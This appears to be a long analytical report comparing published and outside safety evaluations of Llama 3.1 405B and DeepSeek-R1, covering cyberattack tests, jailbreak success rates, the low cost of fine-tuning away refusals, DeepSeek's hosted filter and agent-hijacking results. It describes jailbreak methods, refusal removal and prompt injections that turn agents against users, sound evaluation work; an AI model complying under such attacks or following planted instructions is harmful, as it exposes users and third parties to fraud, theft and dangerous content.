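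On Meta's test of exploiting flaws in small, artificial programs, Llama 3.1 405B did better than every other model tested and beat GPT-4 Turbo by more than a fifth. Meta still judged that the model offered no breakthrough, because language models had not outperformed conventional tools on real programs.

Meta describes the 405B in both the human study and the ransomware test as "unmoderated" but doesn't define the word, which could mean a model without refusal training or just one without a filter around it. For the phishing test, Meta states that it used "helpful-only" versions of Llama 3 so that safety training would not affect the scores. The Center for AI Policy was therefore wrong, at least about this test, to suggest that Meta had tested only the safest version. Meta could presumably have used a helpful-only model in the biological trial too.

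### Simulated phishing

Spear-phishing is fraud aimed at a particular person, often through messages that draw on their job or interests. Meta used a language model to generate detailed profiles of victims. The model under test then chatted with a simulated victim and tried to persuade it to do something unsafe, such as installing malware. Llama 3 70B both simulated the victim and judged whether each attack had worked. It rated 14% of the 405B's attempts as successful, and 24% of the 70B's.

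These percentages don't estimate how many people would fall for the messages. A simulated victim has no money or job to lose, and it might be easier to persuade than a person, or harder because it was trained on so much text about phishing. Llama is both the victim and the judge, so it can overrate the same argument in both roles, and the judge provides little independent check.

The 70B's higher score is a reason for particular caution. Meta ran 250 test cases per model, so chance is unlikely to explain a gap of ten percentage points. The smaller model may be better at this kind of persuasion. But its victim and judge were copies of itself, so it may have scored higher simply because its style of writing works well on its own copies. Meta could have tested this by repeating the conversations with a different company's model as victim and judge.

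Meta compared the judge's ratings with those of four people, who read ten conversations per model without knowing which model had written them. The people gave the 405B an average of 2.62 out of 5 for persuasiveness, compared with 2.90 for GPT-4 Turbo. Their ratings correlated closely with the judge's (0.89). This agreement supports the judge's ratings of how persuasive the messages sounded, but it doesn't validate the success rates, because the reviewers were not targets of the fraud.

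Meta's judge rated GPT-4 Turbo and Qwen 2 72B, an open-weight model already available, as significantly more successful than the 405B. Meta therefore considered Llama unlikely to add to the danger that existing models posed. Simulating the victim is less of a problem when ranking models than when estimating a success rate, provided that the simulated victim doesn't favour one model's style. But the test had no human fraudsters for comparison, so it didn't measure how much any of these models would help one.

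### Capture-the-flag exercises

The first outside results came within weeks of the release. Zhang, Perry and colleagues (2024), in *Cybench*, tested the 405B and seven other models on 40 exercises from professional capture-the-flag competitions. In these competitions, teams look for a weakness in a system and exploit it to retrieve a secret piece of text, the flag. The researchers at Stanford University ran the exercises once with no hints and once with each exercise broken down into a series of questions leading to the flag. Four of the eight models scored as follows:

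| Model | Flags found without hints | Flags found with guiding questions | Share of guiding questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17.5% | 15.0% | 43.9% |
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 17.5% | 28.7% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 7.5% | 15.0% | 20.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 5.0% | 7.5% | 8.2% |

Without guiding questions, the 405B solved three of the 40 exercises. The hardest of them had taken the fastest human team nine minutes, while the hardest in the set had taken almost 25 hours. The guiding questions doubled its total to six, the same as Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. That may mean the 405B could carry out some steps it could not have planned by itself, but a difference of three exercises is too small to be sure.

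These scores fit Meta's account of a model with some hacking skill but no breakthrough. The 405B exploited weaknesses here, which it never managed in Meta's ransomware test, but these exercises were self-contained puzzles, while the ransomware test required finding a way into a Windows server. Zhang and colleagues did not measure uplift, and their scores are minimums too, because they gave each model only one attempt per exercise and, without hints, at most 15 steps.

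Zhang and colleagues also tested the released 405B with its refusal training intact, and it never refused on safety grounds. Their prompt presented the work as a security assessment, and only two Claude models ever refused. At least for exercises framed this way, the researchers found no sign that the safeguards lowered 405B's score.

### What better tools changed

Zhang and colleagues tried several agent designs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, allowing three attempts per exercise. Without hints, a more flexible command line raised Claude's score from 17.5% to 20.0% but lowered GPT-4o's from 17.5% to 10.0%. They suggest that the extra options can help or confuse a model. One model's gain from better tools therefore doesn't reliably predict another's, and the researchers didn't repeat this comparison with Llama.

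Singer, Jain and colleagues (2025) reported much larger gains in *On the Feasibility of Using LLMs to Execute Multistage Network Attacks*, for which they built ten test networks of 25 to 50 machines, some modelled on real breaches. An attacker had to get into one machine, move through others and steal data or reach critical equipment. When three leading closed models wrote their own commands, as in Meta's test, they almost always failed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the only partial success, stealing one of 25 files. In the two networks the researchers analysed in detail, 229 of the models' 235 relevant and correct commands were scans that located machines. Meta had likewise found that Llama was competent at reconnaissance but failed at exploitation.

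Singer and colleagues then built Incalmo, a program that converts broad tasks chosen by the model, such as scanning a network or moving to another machine, into commands. With Incalmo, models achieved at least part of the goal in nine of the ten networks and all of it in five. Smaller models using Incalmo did better than larger ones without it.

A later version of the work tested 40 networks. Using Incalmo, Claude Sonnet 4 obtained at least one target in 37 of them. The researchers also tried newer models with earlier agent designs, including Meta's from *CYBERSECEVAL 3*. The best of these combinations also used Sonnet 4 and succeeded in three of the 40 networks, so the difference came from the tools.

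Incalmo's code supplied much of the hacking skill. When the researchers removed the broad tasks and had models choose among smaller predefined steps, none of the ten models tested succeeded in any of the ten networks. The networks also had no defenders. The study shows that a model can direct a capable attack program, which is easier than carrying out the whole attack itself.

Singer and colleagues tried Llama 3 but don't say which size. They give no scores for it, but report that it couldn't execute commands correctly and that they got meaningful results only with closed models. If they used one of the smaller versions, the 405B might have done better.

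These findings are consistent with what Meta observed the 405B do. Zhang and colleagues tested the same model and found it behind the best closed ones, while Singer and colleagues found that stronger models also failed with simple agents. The Incalmo results weaken Meta's prediction that attackers were unlikely to succeed with agents based on Llama 3, because that prediction relied on a single basic agent. Anyone who kept the weights from July 2024 can connect them to tools written years later. To refute the prediction, someone would have to attack a network successfully using the 405B itself with such a tool. To show uplift, they would also have to show that the attacker did better with the 405B than with the tool alone.

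## Llama 3.1 405B: refusals, jailbreaks and removal of the safeguards

Meta also made claims about how well Llama 3.1 405B refuses harmful requests. Outsiders can test refusals far more easily than they can repeat a trial with human participants, because anyone can download the model and attack it. Several groups have done so, and others have measured what it costs to remove the refusals from Llama models.

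### Meta's violation rates

Meta measured the 405B's violation rate and false refusal rate on its own benchmarks, which have more than 4,000 prompts for each language or capability. The harmful prompts ranged from blunt requests to elaborate jailbreaks. Meta chose harmless prompts that sounded a little like harmful ones, such as a question about how to steal the spotlight from a friend.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* compares the 405B with two commercial systems and one open-weight model. Without a filter, the 405B had a significantly lower violation rate than the open-weight model but refused more harmless requests. With Meta's filter, Llama Guard 3, it was at least as safe as the commercial systems in every language it supported, and Meta called its false refusal rate competitive. Meta said it didn't name the competitors because the benchmarks were internal and outsiders could not reproduce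 the figures. Readers therefore can't judge how strong the competitors were.

Meta reports that, in English, checking both prompts and answers with Llama Guard 3 cut violations by 86% but raised false refusals by 102%, relative to the 405B alone. False refusals rose because the filter also catches harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. If the unfiltered model answered 50 of 1,000 harmful requests and refused 50 of 1,000 harmless ones, the filter would change those numbers to 7 and 101.

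Most of the rise in false refusals came from checking the prompts. When Meta filtered only the answers, violations fell by 75% and false refusals rose by 25%. The full filter was weaker in other languages, cutting violations by 51% in Thai and 48% in Italian.

A company with a public chatbot may accept some extra refusals to avoid embarrassment or legal trouble, and Meta lets it choose which categories of harm the filter covers. But the 86% reduction applies only if the deployer runs the filter, and someone misusing a downloaded copy has no reason to run it.

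### What Meta's red team admitted

Meta's red team found that multi-turn conversations mostly led to more harmful answers than single prompts did. Several kinds of attack kept working on successive versions of the model during training, particularly when combined. The team also found that the model could have difficulty recovering once it had started to produce harmful content, and expected this problem to become more common as models handled longer conversations.

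Cisco, the network equipment company, later found the same pattern in eight other open-weight models. Its *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (2025) reported that multi-turn attacks succeeded 2 to 10 times as often as single-prompt attacks. The Llama model tested was Llama 3.3 70B, which is newer and smaller than the 405B, so the results are only indirect evidence about the 405B.

Meta also reported that the 405B complied with 10.4% of malicious requests to misuse a tool for running code, compared with 3.8% for the 70B. Prompt injections, which hide instructions in material that a model reads, succeeded against the 405B 21.7% of the time. However, Meta said that extra training had effectively neutralized attacks that rely on very long prompts.

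"The Llama 3 Herd of Models" says in its limitations section that skilled attackers may get Llama 3 to produce harmful content and that people may find new jailbreaks. Meta therefore never claimed that the refusals would stop a determined attacker.

### Outside tests with very different results

The highest attack success rate in outside tests comes from an early 2025 comparison by Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania, in which a program searched for a jailbreak for each of 50 harmful requests. TechRadar's *DeepSeek ‘incredibly vulnerable’ to attacks, research claims* reports a 96% success rate against Llama 3.1 405B, compared with 26% against OpenAI's o1-preview. With only 50 requests, the 95% confidence interval for the 405B runs from about 86% to 99%.

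Other evaluators got much lower figures. For *Adversarial Robustness*, staff at Scale AI, an American data company, wrote 1,000 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. *FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025), also from Scale AI, used 500 prompts written by experts about weapons, terrorism and crime, and graded each answer against its own list of four to seven yes-or-no questions. *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models would carry out harmful tasks with simulated tools, such as ordering a fake passport. Gray Swan (2025), an AI security company, ran a month-long public contest with the UK AI Security Institute in which people tried to make 22 models break their rules.

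| Test | Attack | Result for the 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Scale AI, general harm | 1,000 prompts written in advance | 10 seriously harmful answers (1%) |
| Gray Swan | Contestants adapting as they went | Success in 5.89% of chats |
| Andriushchenko and colleagues | A general-purpose jailbreak template | 92.0% of tasks refused (91.2% without the template) |
| Knight and colleagues | 500 expert prompts written in advance | Average risk score of 20.61 out of 100 |
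| Cisco | A program searching for a jailbreak for each request | Success on 96% of requests |

Much of the gap between 1% and 96% comes from what each evaluator counted. Gray Swan divided successes by chats, and contestants succeeded in 3,380 of their 57,382 chats with the 405B. But they also got every model to produce all 44 of the contest's target behaviors. If Gray Swan had counted the share of targets that anyone hit, as Cisco did, the 405B would have scored 100%.

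A low success rate per attempt can become a high one when the attacker keeps trying. If each attempt independently had a 5.89% chance, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts would be:

1 − (1 − 0.0589)^50 ≈ 95%

Real attempts are not independent, and models refuse some requests much more reliably than others. Still, the calculation shows that equally weak refusals could produce both Gray Swan's 5.89% and Cisco's 96%.

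Prompts written in advance can't adapt to the model's replies. Scale AI's staff wrote 91.5% of their general prompts without any particular model in mind, so the 405B mostly faced attacks that nobody had tuned to it. Andriushchenko and colleagues' template, also general-purpose, made leading models much more compliant overall but had almost no effect on the 405B, which suggests that the 405B was good at refusing ready-made attacks.

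The evaluators also set different standards for a harmful answer. Scale AI counted an answer as seriously harmful only if three specialists agreed, and it put phishing emails in a lower category. Cisco looked for any jailbreak that got the model to comply with the request. It used automatic detection with human checks. Cisco could easily count an answer as a successful jailbreak when Scale AI would not have rated it seriously harmful.

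The evaluators also disagreed about which models were safer, and their scoring rules don't explain why. In Scale AI's general test, OpenAI's GPT-4o gave 67 seriously harmful answers, against 10 for the 405B. GPT-4o's risk score on Scale AI's *Fortress* leaderboard was 47.18, more than twice the 405B's. But GPT-4o did better in Gray Swan's contest, where attacks succeeded in 2.41% of its chats, while the 405B had the third-highest attack success rate of the 22 models. The contest included prompt injections and attempts to extract secrets, which have little to do with refusing a question about weapons. Meta had also found Llama 3 more susceptible to prompt injection than OpenAI's earlier GPT-4 Turbo, so the 405B may be better at refusing harmful questions than at resisting manipulation of its tools.

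Cisco's way of counting is the most relevant for a downloaded model, because an attacker can keep trying and nobody will close their account. The 96% is good evidence that persistence gets past the 405B's refusals. It is very weak evidence about the harm that follows, because the count doesn't measure how useful the answers are and many of the requests had nothing to do with weapons or serious cyberattacks.

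### The cost of removing the refusals

An attacker who alters the weights doesn't need to find a jailbreak for each request. *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish, 2023) had already reported that Llama 2 refused only 5 of 520 harmful requests after the researchers altered its weights. Estimates from that period usually put the cost of such a change at about $200.

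The cost of removing refusals had fallen a long way by the time Meta released the 405B. Volkov (2024) measured it on the April 2024 Llama 3 models in *Badllama 3*, a paper written for the research group Palisade Research three weeks before the release. Removing the refusals from the 8B model took five minutes on one processor and cost less than $0.50. The 70B took 45 minutes and cost less than $2.50, about one-eightieth of the Llama 2 figure. Newer methods were faster still, and Volkov also altered the 8B in half an hour on a free online service.

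Most people who want a model without refusals don't have to make it themselves. According to Volkov, somebody published a high-quality version of Llama 3 70B that had no refusals 20 days after Meta released the original. One person can also share the alteration as a small file that others add to their own copy of the model.

Volkov found that the altered models lost very little general ability, as measured by multiple-choice exams. This matters because a model that complied with every request but had lost its knowledge of chemistry would be of little use to an attacker. There is less evidence about the quality of the harmful answers, which Volkov had judged only by eye at that stage. The altered models complied about as often as models under the best known jailbreaks, but he points out that this rate counts attempts to answer, so a model could score well while writing gibberish.

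The quoted costs also cover only computing. Volkov reused training data from earlier projects. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) likewise reports removing the refusals from Llama 3 8B with about ten minutes of training, but notes that preparing good data took real effort. Someone starting from nothing would probably spend more on labour than on computing.

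Neither group tested the 405B, but Volkov's figures allow a rough estimate. The 70B has almost nine times as many parameters as the 8B and took nine times as long. If time and cost rose in proportion to size, the 405B would need about four and a half hours of processor time, at a cost of about $15. The true cost would be higher, because the model doesn't fit on one processor and spreading it over several is less efficient. But even if it were 100 times higher, $1,500 would not stop anybody with a serious plan and access to the hardware.

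*Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) compared recent open-weight models from four developers with their predecessors and found that removing refusals had not become uniformly harder.

### The objection from the Center for AI Policy

The Center for AI Policy objected that Meta seemed to have tested only the version trained to refuse, and called this "a closed-source safety test on an open-source AI system". A company that hosts its own model can reasonably test only the version it serves, but Meta was inviting people to change the weights. The group urged Congress to set minimum standards for safety testing.

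The costs Volkov measured strengthen the objection more than the group's own $200 figure did, at least for the biological and chemical trial. The Center's post includes no reply from Meta. In the limitations section of its paper, Meta warns about jailbreaks but doesn't mention altered weights, although it had known since Llama 2 that people could remove the refusals.

### Which of Meta's statements this evidence affects

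No outside result directly contradicts Meta's violation rates, because nobody outside the company can rerun the benchmarks. Scale AI's results fit the pattern Meta described. Of the 26 models in the *Fortress* ranking, the 405B had the fifth-lowest risk score and the fourth-highest rate of refusing harmless requests (6.03%).

The Gray Swan contest gives a reason to doubt Meta's claim that the 405B was significantly safer than a commercial competitor when using web search. The 405B was among the easiest models to manipulate in the contest, which was built largely around tools. This does not refute the claim, because the contest covered much more than search and included newer models, and Meta did not name the competitor. Neither Cisco nor Gray Swan mentions running Llama Guard 3, so their results do not affect the figures for it.

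Cisco's 96% attack success rate shows that the refusals do not withstand determined attack, but this does not contradict Meta, which conceded that they might not. These tests do not refute the no-uplift assurance either, because none of them measured uplift. They do weaken the evidence for its biological and chemical part, because refusals may have held back the teams in Meta's planning trial, and an attacker could remove those refusals cheaply. The cyberattack evidence is less affected, because refusals seem to have played little part in those tests.

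## DeepSeek-R1: what the developer said about safety

Unlike Meta, which made claims about Llama 3.1 405B that outsiders could check, DeepSeek said very little about safety when it released R1 in January 2025. It didn't publish safety results until September, eight months after the weights became available to download. DeepSeek was candid in places, but the most favorable results depend on a hosted filter that the download doesn't include.

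### The paper and announcements of January 2025

R1 is a reasoning model, which writes out its reasoning before the final answer. DeepSeek trained it largely by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many answers and training reinforces those that earn a reward. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the paper released with the model, the last round of training also rewarded harmlessness. DeepSeek judged helpfulness on the final answer alone but harmlessness on the reasoning as well, so dangerous material in the reasoning would count against the model even if the answer left it out.

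DeepSeek didn't report how well R1's safety training worked. It tested R1 on 20 benchmarks of knowledge, writing, coding and mathematics, none of which measures safety. In its results, DeepSeek mentions safety training only to explain why R1 got 63.7% on a set of factual questions in Chinese, compared with 68.0% for DeepSeek-V3, its earlier general-purpose model. DeepSeek attributes the drop mainly to refusals R1 learned in safety training, and says R1 could have scored over 70% without that training. It doesn't say which questions R1 refused.

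The paper doesn't mention weapons, cyberattacks or what people might do with the model after downloading it. Its closing list of weaknesses covers problems such as language mixing and sensitivity to prompt wording. DeepSeek (2025) also published a short note, *DeepSeek-R1 Release*, which covers performance, licensing and prices but not safety. These documents establish only that DeepSeek published no safety tests at release. It may have run some without publishing the results.

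Stanford CRFM, a research centre that grades AI developers on disclosure, came to the same view in its *DeepSeek Transparency Report*. It gave DeepSeek no credit for publishing risk evaluations at release or for naming outside pre-release evaluators. It did give credit for listing the risks that DeepSeek considers. The misuse risks on that list are privacy, copyright, data security, content safety, bias and discrimination. The centre's example of a good answer includes cybersecurity and the design of biological weapons.

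DeepSeek's terms of service forbid content that gives instructions for a crime or facilitates terrorism. But these terms govern DeepSeek's own services, which someone running a downloaded copy of the model isn't using.

DeepSeek also dropped a restriction that had applied to downloads of its earlier models. In a FAQ about its previous model licence, DeepSeek said that the licence prohibited illegal or hazardous uses and that anyone distributing an altered model had to pass the restrictions on. In the licence itself, DeepSeek also required developers to make their own users comply. For R1, DeepSeek switched to the MIT licence, a short, standard software licence with no rules about use. In the fuller announcement, translated in Geopolitechs' *DeepSeek Launches Next-Generation Model on Par with OpenAI-o1 Official Version*, DeepSeek explained that non-standard licences could increase the "cognitive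 burden on developers". A licence clause would not stop a terrorist, so the change probably made little practical difference, but it removed the only place where DeepSeek had told downloaders that some uses were off limits.

### The other models released the same day

DeepSeek released seven other models with R1 and trained them even less for safety. One was R1-Zero, an earlier experiment rewarded only for correct answers and proper formatting. The paper describes no harmlessness training for it. R1-Zero's output was harder to read and sometimes mixed languages, but the model scored 73.3% on GPQA Diamond, the set of hard science questions, slightly above R1's 71.5%. Someone who wanted R1's scientific ability without its refusals may therefore have been able to use R1-Zero unmodified. This is a plausible inference, as DeepSeek hasn't reported how often R1-Zero refuses.

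The other six were smaller Qwen and Llama models that DeepSeek had trained on about 800,000 examples, most of them R1's worked solutions to reasoning problems. DeepSeek gave these models no reinforcement learning, so they didn't go through the stage that rewarded harmlessness in R1. Some may have kept the refusal behavior their original developers had trained into them. DeepSeek didn't measure whether they had in January, and its September safety tables cover only R1 and V3.

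### How the hosted filter works

In September 2025, *Nature* published a revised version of the paper as *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. The supplementary material includes a safety report, in which DeepSeek acknowledges that releasing models openly "introduces potential risks of misuse". The first of the report's five parts describes the filter that DeepSeek uses on its own service and calls a risk control system. The other four give test results, mostly with and without that filter.

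After each exchange, the filter compares the user's message with a list of keywords that often appear in risky conversations. If it finds a match, it sends the message and R1's answer to DeepSeek-V3, along with a prompt that sets out 11 safety standards. V3 checks whether the answer breaks any of them, and the service can then withdraw an answer that does.

DeepSeek published the whole prompt. One standard covers advice on hacking and on making weapons, drugs or "controlled biochemicals". In another, DeepSeek warns V3 that the user may have manipulated R1, and instructs it to count unsafe content as a violation even if R1 added a disclaimer. The remaining standards range from compliance with local policies and laws to predictions of earthquakes and stock market crashes. DeepSeek didn't publish the keyword list that determines which conversations V3 reviews.

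None of this comes with R1's weights. People who run R1 themselves could build a similar filter, since the prompt and V3's weights are public. DeepSeek twice recommends that companies offering R1 to the public do so, and suggests they adapt the standards to their needs. The advice is sensible for a business, but DeepSeek gave it eight months after releasing R1, so anyone who deployed the model at release did so without it.

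### The comparison with closed models

DeepSeek compared R1 with three closed models: Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o. It ran four sets of tests:

- **Six public benchmarks.** These cover dangerous requests, social bias and excessive refusal, among other things. One of them is HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests.
- **In-house questions.** DeepSeek wrote 20 questions in Chinese for each of 28 kinds of harm and translated them into English, for 1,120 in total. GPT-4o labelled each answer safe, unsafe or a refusal, and agreed with human graders on more than 95% of a sample.
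- **Other languages.** DeepSeek translated the in-house questions into 50 languages. It used only a sample of them for the less common ones, which gave 9,330 questions.
- **Jailbreaks.** DeepSeek collected 2,232 jailbreak templates and combined them at random with the in-house questions.

| Test | R1 with filter | R1 without filter | Closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six benchmarks, average safety score (higher is safer) | 95.0 | 85.9 | 92.2 to 94.6 |
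| HarmBench alone, safety score (higher is safer) | 89.3 | 35.0 | 72.7 to 84.0 |
| In-house questions, unsafe answers | 8.5% | 25.2% | 9.0% to 22.0% |
| 50 languages, safety score (higher is safer) | 85.9 | 74.2 | 75.2 to 88.3 (o1 not tested) |
| In-house questions under jailbreak, unsafe answers | 4.3% | 85.9% | 12.1% to 30.4% |

(The number 85.9 appears three times, by coincidence, with three different meanings.)

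With the filter, R1 did better than every closed model in four of the five rows, but without it, R1 did worse than all of them in every row. DeepSeek's statement that R1's safety on the public benchmarks is comparable to that of other leading models is therefore true of the filtered version on its website, but not of the downloadable model.

Security Boulevard's *DeepSeek Reveals AI Safety Risks in Landmark Study* reported that DeepSeek's models did "slightly better" than o1 and GPT-4o on standard safety tests, but didn't mention that this result depended on the filter. It did report that R1 became "relatively unsafe" on the in-house questions once the filter was off.

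DeepSeek notes that the other companies' scores include whatever filters those companies use, so comparing filtered R1 with filtered Claude is a fair way to compare the two services. For assessing misuse risk, the right comparison is between unfiltered R1 and filtered Claude, because an attacker can download R1 without a filter but can only reach Claude through Anthropic's service. That comparison would not fairly measure how well each company trained its model.

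### Why the average hides most of the difference

The fall in the six-benchmark average, from 95.0 to 85.9, looks modest because it comes entirely from HarmBench, the only benchmark on which DeepSeek gives R1 an unfiltered score. Both averages use the same figures for the other five. DeepSeek took four of those figures from an independent platform and doesn't say whether any filter was active when the tests ran. If the filter raised any of those scores, the true unfiltered average would be lower than 85.9.

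The models also score similarly on the five benchmarks other than HarmBench, where the closed models average between 95.6 and 96.8 and R1 averages 96.1. Almost all of the difference between the models is on HarmBench, where removing the filter cuts R1's score by more than half.

DeepSeek attributes R1's poor HarmBench result to its handling of copyright, giving the example of a request for the lyrics of a Louis Armstrong song. Copyright is only one of four areas that DeepSeek lists for HarmBench, and unfiltered R1 failed 65% of the test. Copyright questions would have to make up about two-thirds of the test to account for all of those failures. DeepSeek provides no breakdown by area, so readers can't tell from the report how many of the failures were serious, such as helping with a weapon, and how many were as minor as printing song lyrics.

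Another row in the same table suggests another cause. When DeepSeek hid R1's reasoning, presumably so that the grader saw only the final answer, the unfiltered HarmBench score rose from 35.0 to 58.0. In many cases, R1 seems to have written the harmful material in its reasoning, all of which a person running the weights can read, and left it out of its answer. DeepSeek had trained R1 to keep both its reasoning and its answers harmless, but this result suggests that the training worked less well on the reasoning.

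The scores across languages also need careful reading, because DeepSeek gave four points for a refusal, compared with five for a safe answer and none for an unsafe one. A model that refused every question would score 80 out of 100, ahead of unfiltered R1 (74.2) and GPT-4o (75.2). The filter raises R1's score partly by turning unsafe answers into refusals.

The language test supports one of DeepSeek's favourable conclusions, that unfiltered R1 has no glaring weakness in any one language. Unfiltered R1's scores ranged from 66.8 in Vietnamese to 84.1 in Urdu, whereas V3 scored as low as 50.4 in Somali and GPT-4o as low as 51.0 in Tibetan. But DeepSeek asked these questions directly, without the jailbreaks that were R1's main weakness.

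### R1 under jailbreak

| Model | Unsafe when asked directly | Unsafe under jailbreak | Refused under jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 9.0% | 12.1% | 79.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 26.2% | 21.9% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 13.8% | 29.7% | 25.2% |
| GPT-4o | 22.0% | 30.4% | 57.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3, no filter | 17.6% | 36.4% | 8.9% |
| R1, no filter | 25.2% | 85.9% | 1.9% |
| R1 with filter | 8.5% | 4.3% | 87.3% |

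The jailbreak templates more than tripled unfiltered R1's rate of unsafe answers. DeepSeek's table shows that they also cut its refusal rate from 5.6% to 1.9%, although DeepSeek writes that both rates rose in every model it tested. Unlike R1, the other models often refused the jailbreak prompts.

DeepSeek says open models are more exposed to jailbreaks than closed ones because copies that people run themselves have no filter, but the lack of a filter can't be the main reason for R1's result. V3 without its filter gave unsafe answers 36.4% of the time, not far above GPT-4o, and DeepSeek built V3 and R1 from the same base model. Qwen2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, did slightly better than GPT-4o, although DeepSeek doesn't say whether it tested Qwen through a service with a filter. R1 stands out even among open models, so something in how DeepSeek turned the base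 model into R1 probably made it much easier to jailbreak. DeepSeek doesn't investigate the cause in its report.

DeepSeek changed its grader's instructions for the jailbreak test to help it detect manipulation, so the figures for direct questions and jailbreaks are not strictly comparable. Part of each model's rise could come from stricter grading, but that doesn't explain why R1 rose by 61 percentage points and V3 by only 19, since the same grader marked both.

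The filter would cut the unsafe answers to 1,000 jailbroken questions from 859 to 43, an impressive reduction. With the filter, R1 gave fewer unsafe answers to jailbroken questions than to direct ones, perhaps because jailbreak prompts contain more of the listed keywords, so the filter sends more of those conversations to V3. But the result probably overstates the filter's effectiveness somewhat. DeepSeek designed both the filter and the test questions, and the jailbreak templates seem to have targeted the models rather than the filter. A determined user of the website could look for prompts that get past both the model and the filter.

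The filter achieves this almost entirely by refusing. With the filter, about 8% of R1's answers to jailbroken questions were safe and useful, compared with about 12% without it. On direct questions, the filter raised the refusal rate from 5.6% to 27.3%. Meta's Llama Guard 3 similarly increases refusals, though Meta measured refusals of harmless requests, while DeepSeek's questions were all meant to be sensitive.

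### Where the text and the tables disagree

DeepSeek sorted its 28 kinds of harm into four groups: discrimination, illegal and criminal behaviour, harmful behaviour, and ethical issues. It concluded that R1 performs "exceptionally well" on illegal and criminal behaviour. Without the filter, R1 gave unsafe answers to 28.9% of the questions in that group, the highest rate of any model in the table. GPT-4o was next at 22.5%, and V3 without its filter was at 17.3%.

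DeepSeek's praise fits only the filtered service, which gave unsafe answers 6.6% of the time, less than half Claude's 14.1%. DeepSeek doesn't say that this is the version it means. The filter raised R1's refusals on questions about crime from 8.6% to 39.1%, so the low rate of unsafe answers has little to do with how R1 itself handles these questions. DeepSeek is equally positive about R1 on ethical issues, where the unfiltered model's unsafe-answer rate of 16.9% was lower than GPT-4o's but higher than all the other models'.

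The slip matters most in this category. Illegal and criminal behaviour includes terrorism, drug manufacture and cybercrime, so it is the closest thing in the report to a test of dangerous misuse, and the text would mislead a hurried reader about the downloadable version.

DeepSeek nevertheless published the 85.9% figure alongside the 4.3%, classed its unfiltered model as "relatively unsafe", and released the prompt that other companies would need to copy its filter. Security Boulevard described DeepSeek as the first major AI company to publish peer-reviewed research on the safety risks of its own models. Cisco had already made the weakness public months earlier by publishing its jailbreak results for R1, but DeepSeek was still more open in confirming it with its own figures than it would have been if it had said nothing.

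### What the tests leave out

The safety report contains no test of what R1 can do in biology, chemistry or cyberattacks. Its tests count how often R1 gave an unsafe answer, and nobody checked whether the answers were correct or would help anyone. Every unsafe answer counts equally towards the total, whether it mocks somebody's weight or explains how to break into a network. The 28 kinds of harm tested include cybercrime but not biological or chemical weapons. Cybercrime accounts for 40 of the 1,120 questions, but DeepSeek doesn't publish a separate result for it.

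DeepSeek also tested only the weights as released. It didn't train a copy to stop refusing or try to bring out R1's hazardous abilities as an attacker might, so any evidence on those points has to come from other groups.

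## DeepSeek-R1: outside tests of jailbreaks, safeguard removal and hazardous capability

Outside groups began attacking R1 within days of its release, months before DeepSeek published any safety figures. Most tested whether the model would answer harmful requests, and far fewer tested whether it could do anything dangerous. Those that did learned much more about its capabilities in cyberattacks than in biology.

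### Fifty requests and no refusals

In the best-known test of R1, by Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania, a program found a jailbreak for each of 50 requests that Cisco drew at random from the 400 in HarmBench. The same test found an attack success rate of 96% for Llama 3.1 405B. The whole assessment cost less than $50.

SecurityWeek lists six models in the comparison, and R1 was the only one at 100%. OpenAI's o1-preview, also a reasoning model, had a rate of 26%. GPT-4o's was 86%, according to a commenter on Cisco's post. Another commenter objected that Llama and GPT-4o had not done much better than R1.

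The sample of 50 requests is too small to rank R1 against Llama, but big enough to show that R1 was much easier to jailbreak than the best closed model, o1-preview. With 50 successes in 50, the 95% confidence interval for R1 runs from about 93% to 100%. R1 and Llama differ by only two requests, and if they were equally weak, chance would produce a gap at least that large about half the time. The gap of seven requests between R1 and GPT-4o is probably real, and the gap between R1 and o1-preview is far too large to be chance.

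Cisco ran every model at temperature 0 to make its results repeatable. Temperature controls how random a model's word choices are, and at 0 a model gives nearly the same reply each time it gets the same prompt. An attacker who allows some randomness can resend a failed prompt and may get a different reply. R1's score was already at the maximum, but some of the other models might have done worse if tested this way.

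Cisco also had a commercial interest in an alarming result. Its post describes the method as similar to the one in AI Defense, its own security product, and advises companies to buy third-party guardrails. But the result is supported by DeepSeek's later report that its unfiltered model gave unsafe answers to 85.9% of jailbroken questions.

Cisco's explanation is less well supported. Cisco suggested that DeepSeek's low-cost training methods, including reinforcement learning and distillation (training one model on another's output), may have compromised R1's safety, but it ran no experiment to test this. Reasoning can't be the whole cause, because o1-preview also reasons at length before answering. DeepSeek may have put little effort into safety, as one of the commenters suggested.

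### The US government's evaluation

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the national standards institute NIST, tests AI models for the US government. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models: the original R1, the May 2025 update called R1-0528, and the newer V3.1. It compared them with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks. Some were public, and CAISI had built others privately with universities and federal agencies.

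NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that R1-0528 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the US reference models. The announcement gives no jailbreak rate for the original R1, but it describes R1-0528 as DeepSeek's most secure model, which suggests that the original did no better.

CAISI also tested agent hijacking, which uses prompt injection to turn an AI agent against its user. Agents based on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as those based on leading US models to follow the planted instructions. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and handed over login details. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that R1 tried to send out two-factor login codes in 37% of tests,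 compared with 4% for US models.

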